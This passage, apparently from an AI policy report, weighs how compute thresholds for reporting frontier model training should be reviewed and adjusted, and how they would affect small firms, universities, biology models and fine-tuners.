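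- **The FRONTIER Act.** The official in charge of the two-yearly review could only raise the threshold.

The power to act quickly doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher EU threshold by July 2025 to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. As of April 2026, the Commission had made a review one of its priorities for the year but had not committed to a change.

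In Kumar and Manning's median projection, the number of models above 10^25 grows from 45 to 117 in the two years to the end of 2027. If the threshold stayed there, a regulator with the same staff would have less than half as much time for each model. Pistillo and colleagues warn that slow updates have made definitions of other new technologies useless or even counterproductive. They suggest a fixed review interval, because a study found that US agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when the law set an interval.

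Heim and Koessler wanted US officials to consider updating the threshold at least every couple of months. Reviewing it that often is reasonable, but officials should change it much less often. Developers reserve chips long before a run, and a change in the meantime could make a planned run reportable or exempt it from reporting. Frequent changes would also make it hard to compare records from year to year.

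A threshold that moves automatically with the largest model avoids the delay. Kumar and Manning find that about 15 new models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest, which would give a regulator a steady workload. But the threshold would jump whenever somebody trained a much bigger model. On Epoch AI's estimates, Grok-3 used about nine times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the previous largest model on the list. A threshold at a tenth of the largest model would have risen from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 operations, and a new model trained with 4 × 10^25 would have fallen below it. Developers also keep their totals secret, so their competitors couldn't tell where the threshold was.

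With three tiers, a regulator can revise each threshold separately. The record threshold should rarely change, since keeping a file takes little effort and a stable series is useful. The regulator could review the reporting and audit thresholds once a year, move them in either direction, and give six months' notice. If it raises either threshold too far, the records will still exist.

### Small firms and universities

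The thresholds proposed here would affect few of the start-ups and researchers without compliance staff, the groups that critics of low thresholds worry about burdening with paperwork. A university running 300 H100s all year uses 2.6 million chip-hours, less than a third of the record threshold. A start-up would have to spend about $17 million on rented computing to cross it, and its cloud provider would keep the records. Sastry and colleagues would also exclude consumer-scale hardware and chips not meant for AI, which leaves out almost all individuals.

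The objection is much stronger against special thresholds for biology. Executive Order 14110 set its biology threshold at 10^23 operations, which would take about 83,000 H100-hours and cost $165,000. A well-funded academic group could afford that, and a 330-hour report would add nearly a third to the cost. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that researchers know much less about how these tools' abilities grow with scale. For such models, it would be better to ask for a one-page notice instead of the full report, or to base the reporting duty on what the model is designed to do.

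Small companies that modify somebody else's model can also legitimately object to having the original model's compute counted towards their total. Under such a rule, a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning a model trained with 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer. California's vetoed SB 1047 avoided this by treating a fine-tuned version as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A reporting rule could similarly count only the compute a company adds, and require the company to name the original model.

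As chips get cheaper, the thresholds will cover smaller companies. If prices halve every two years, a 10^25 run that costs $17 million today will cost about $4 million in four years. The annual review should therefore look at who is filing reports as well as how many are filed. If most come from companies with a dozen employees and unremarkable models, the reporting threshold is too low.
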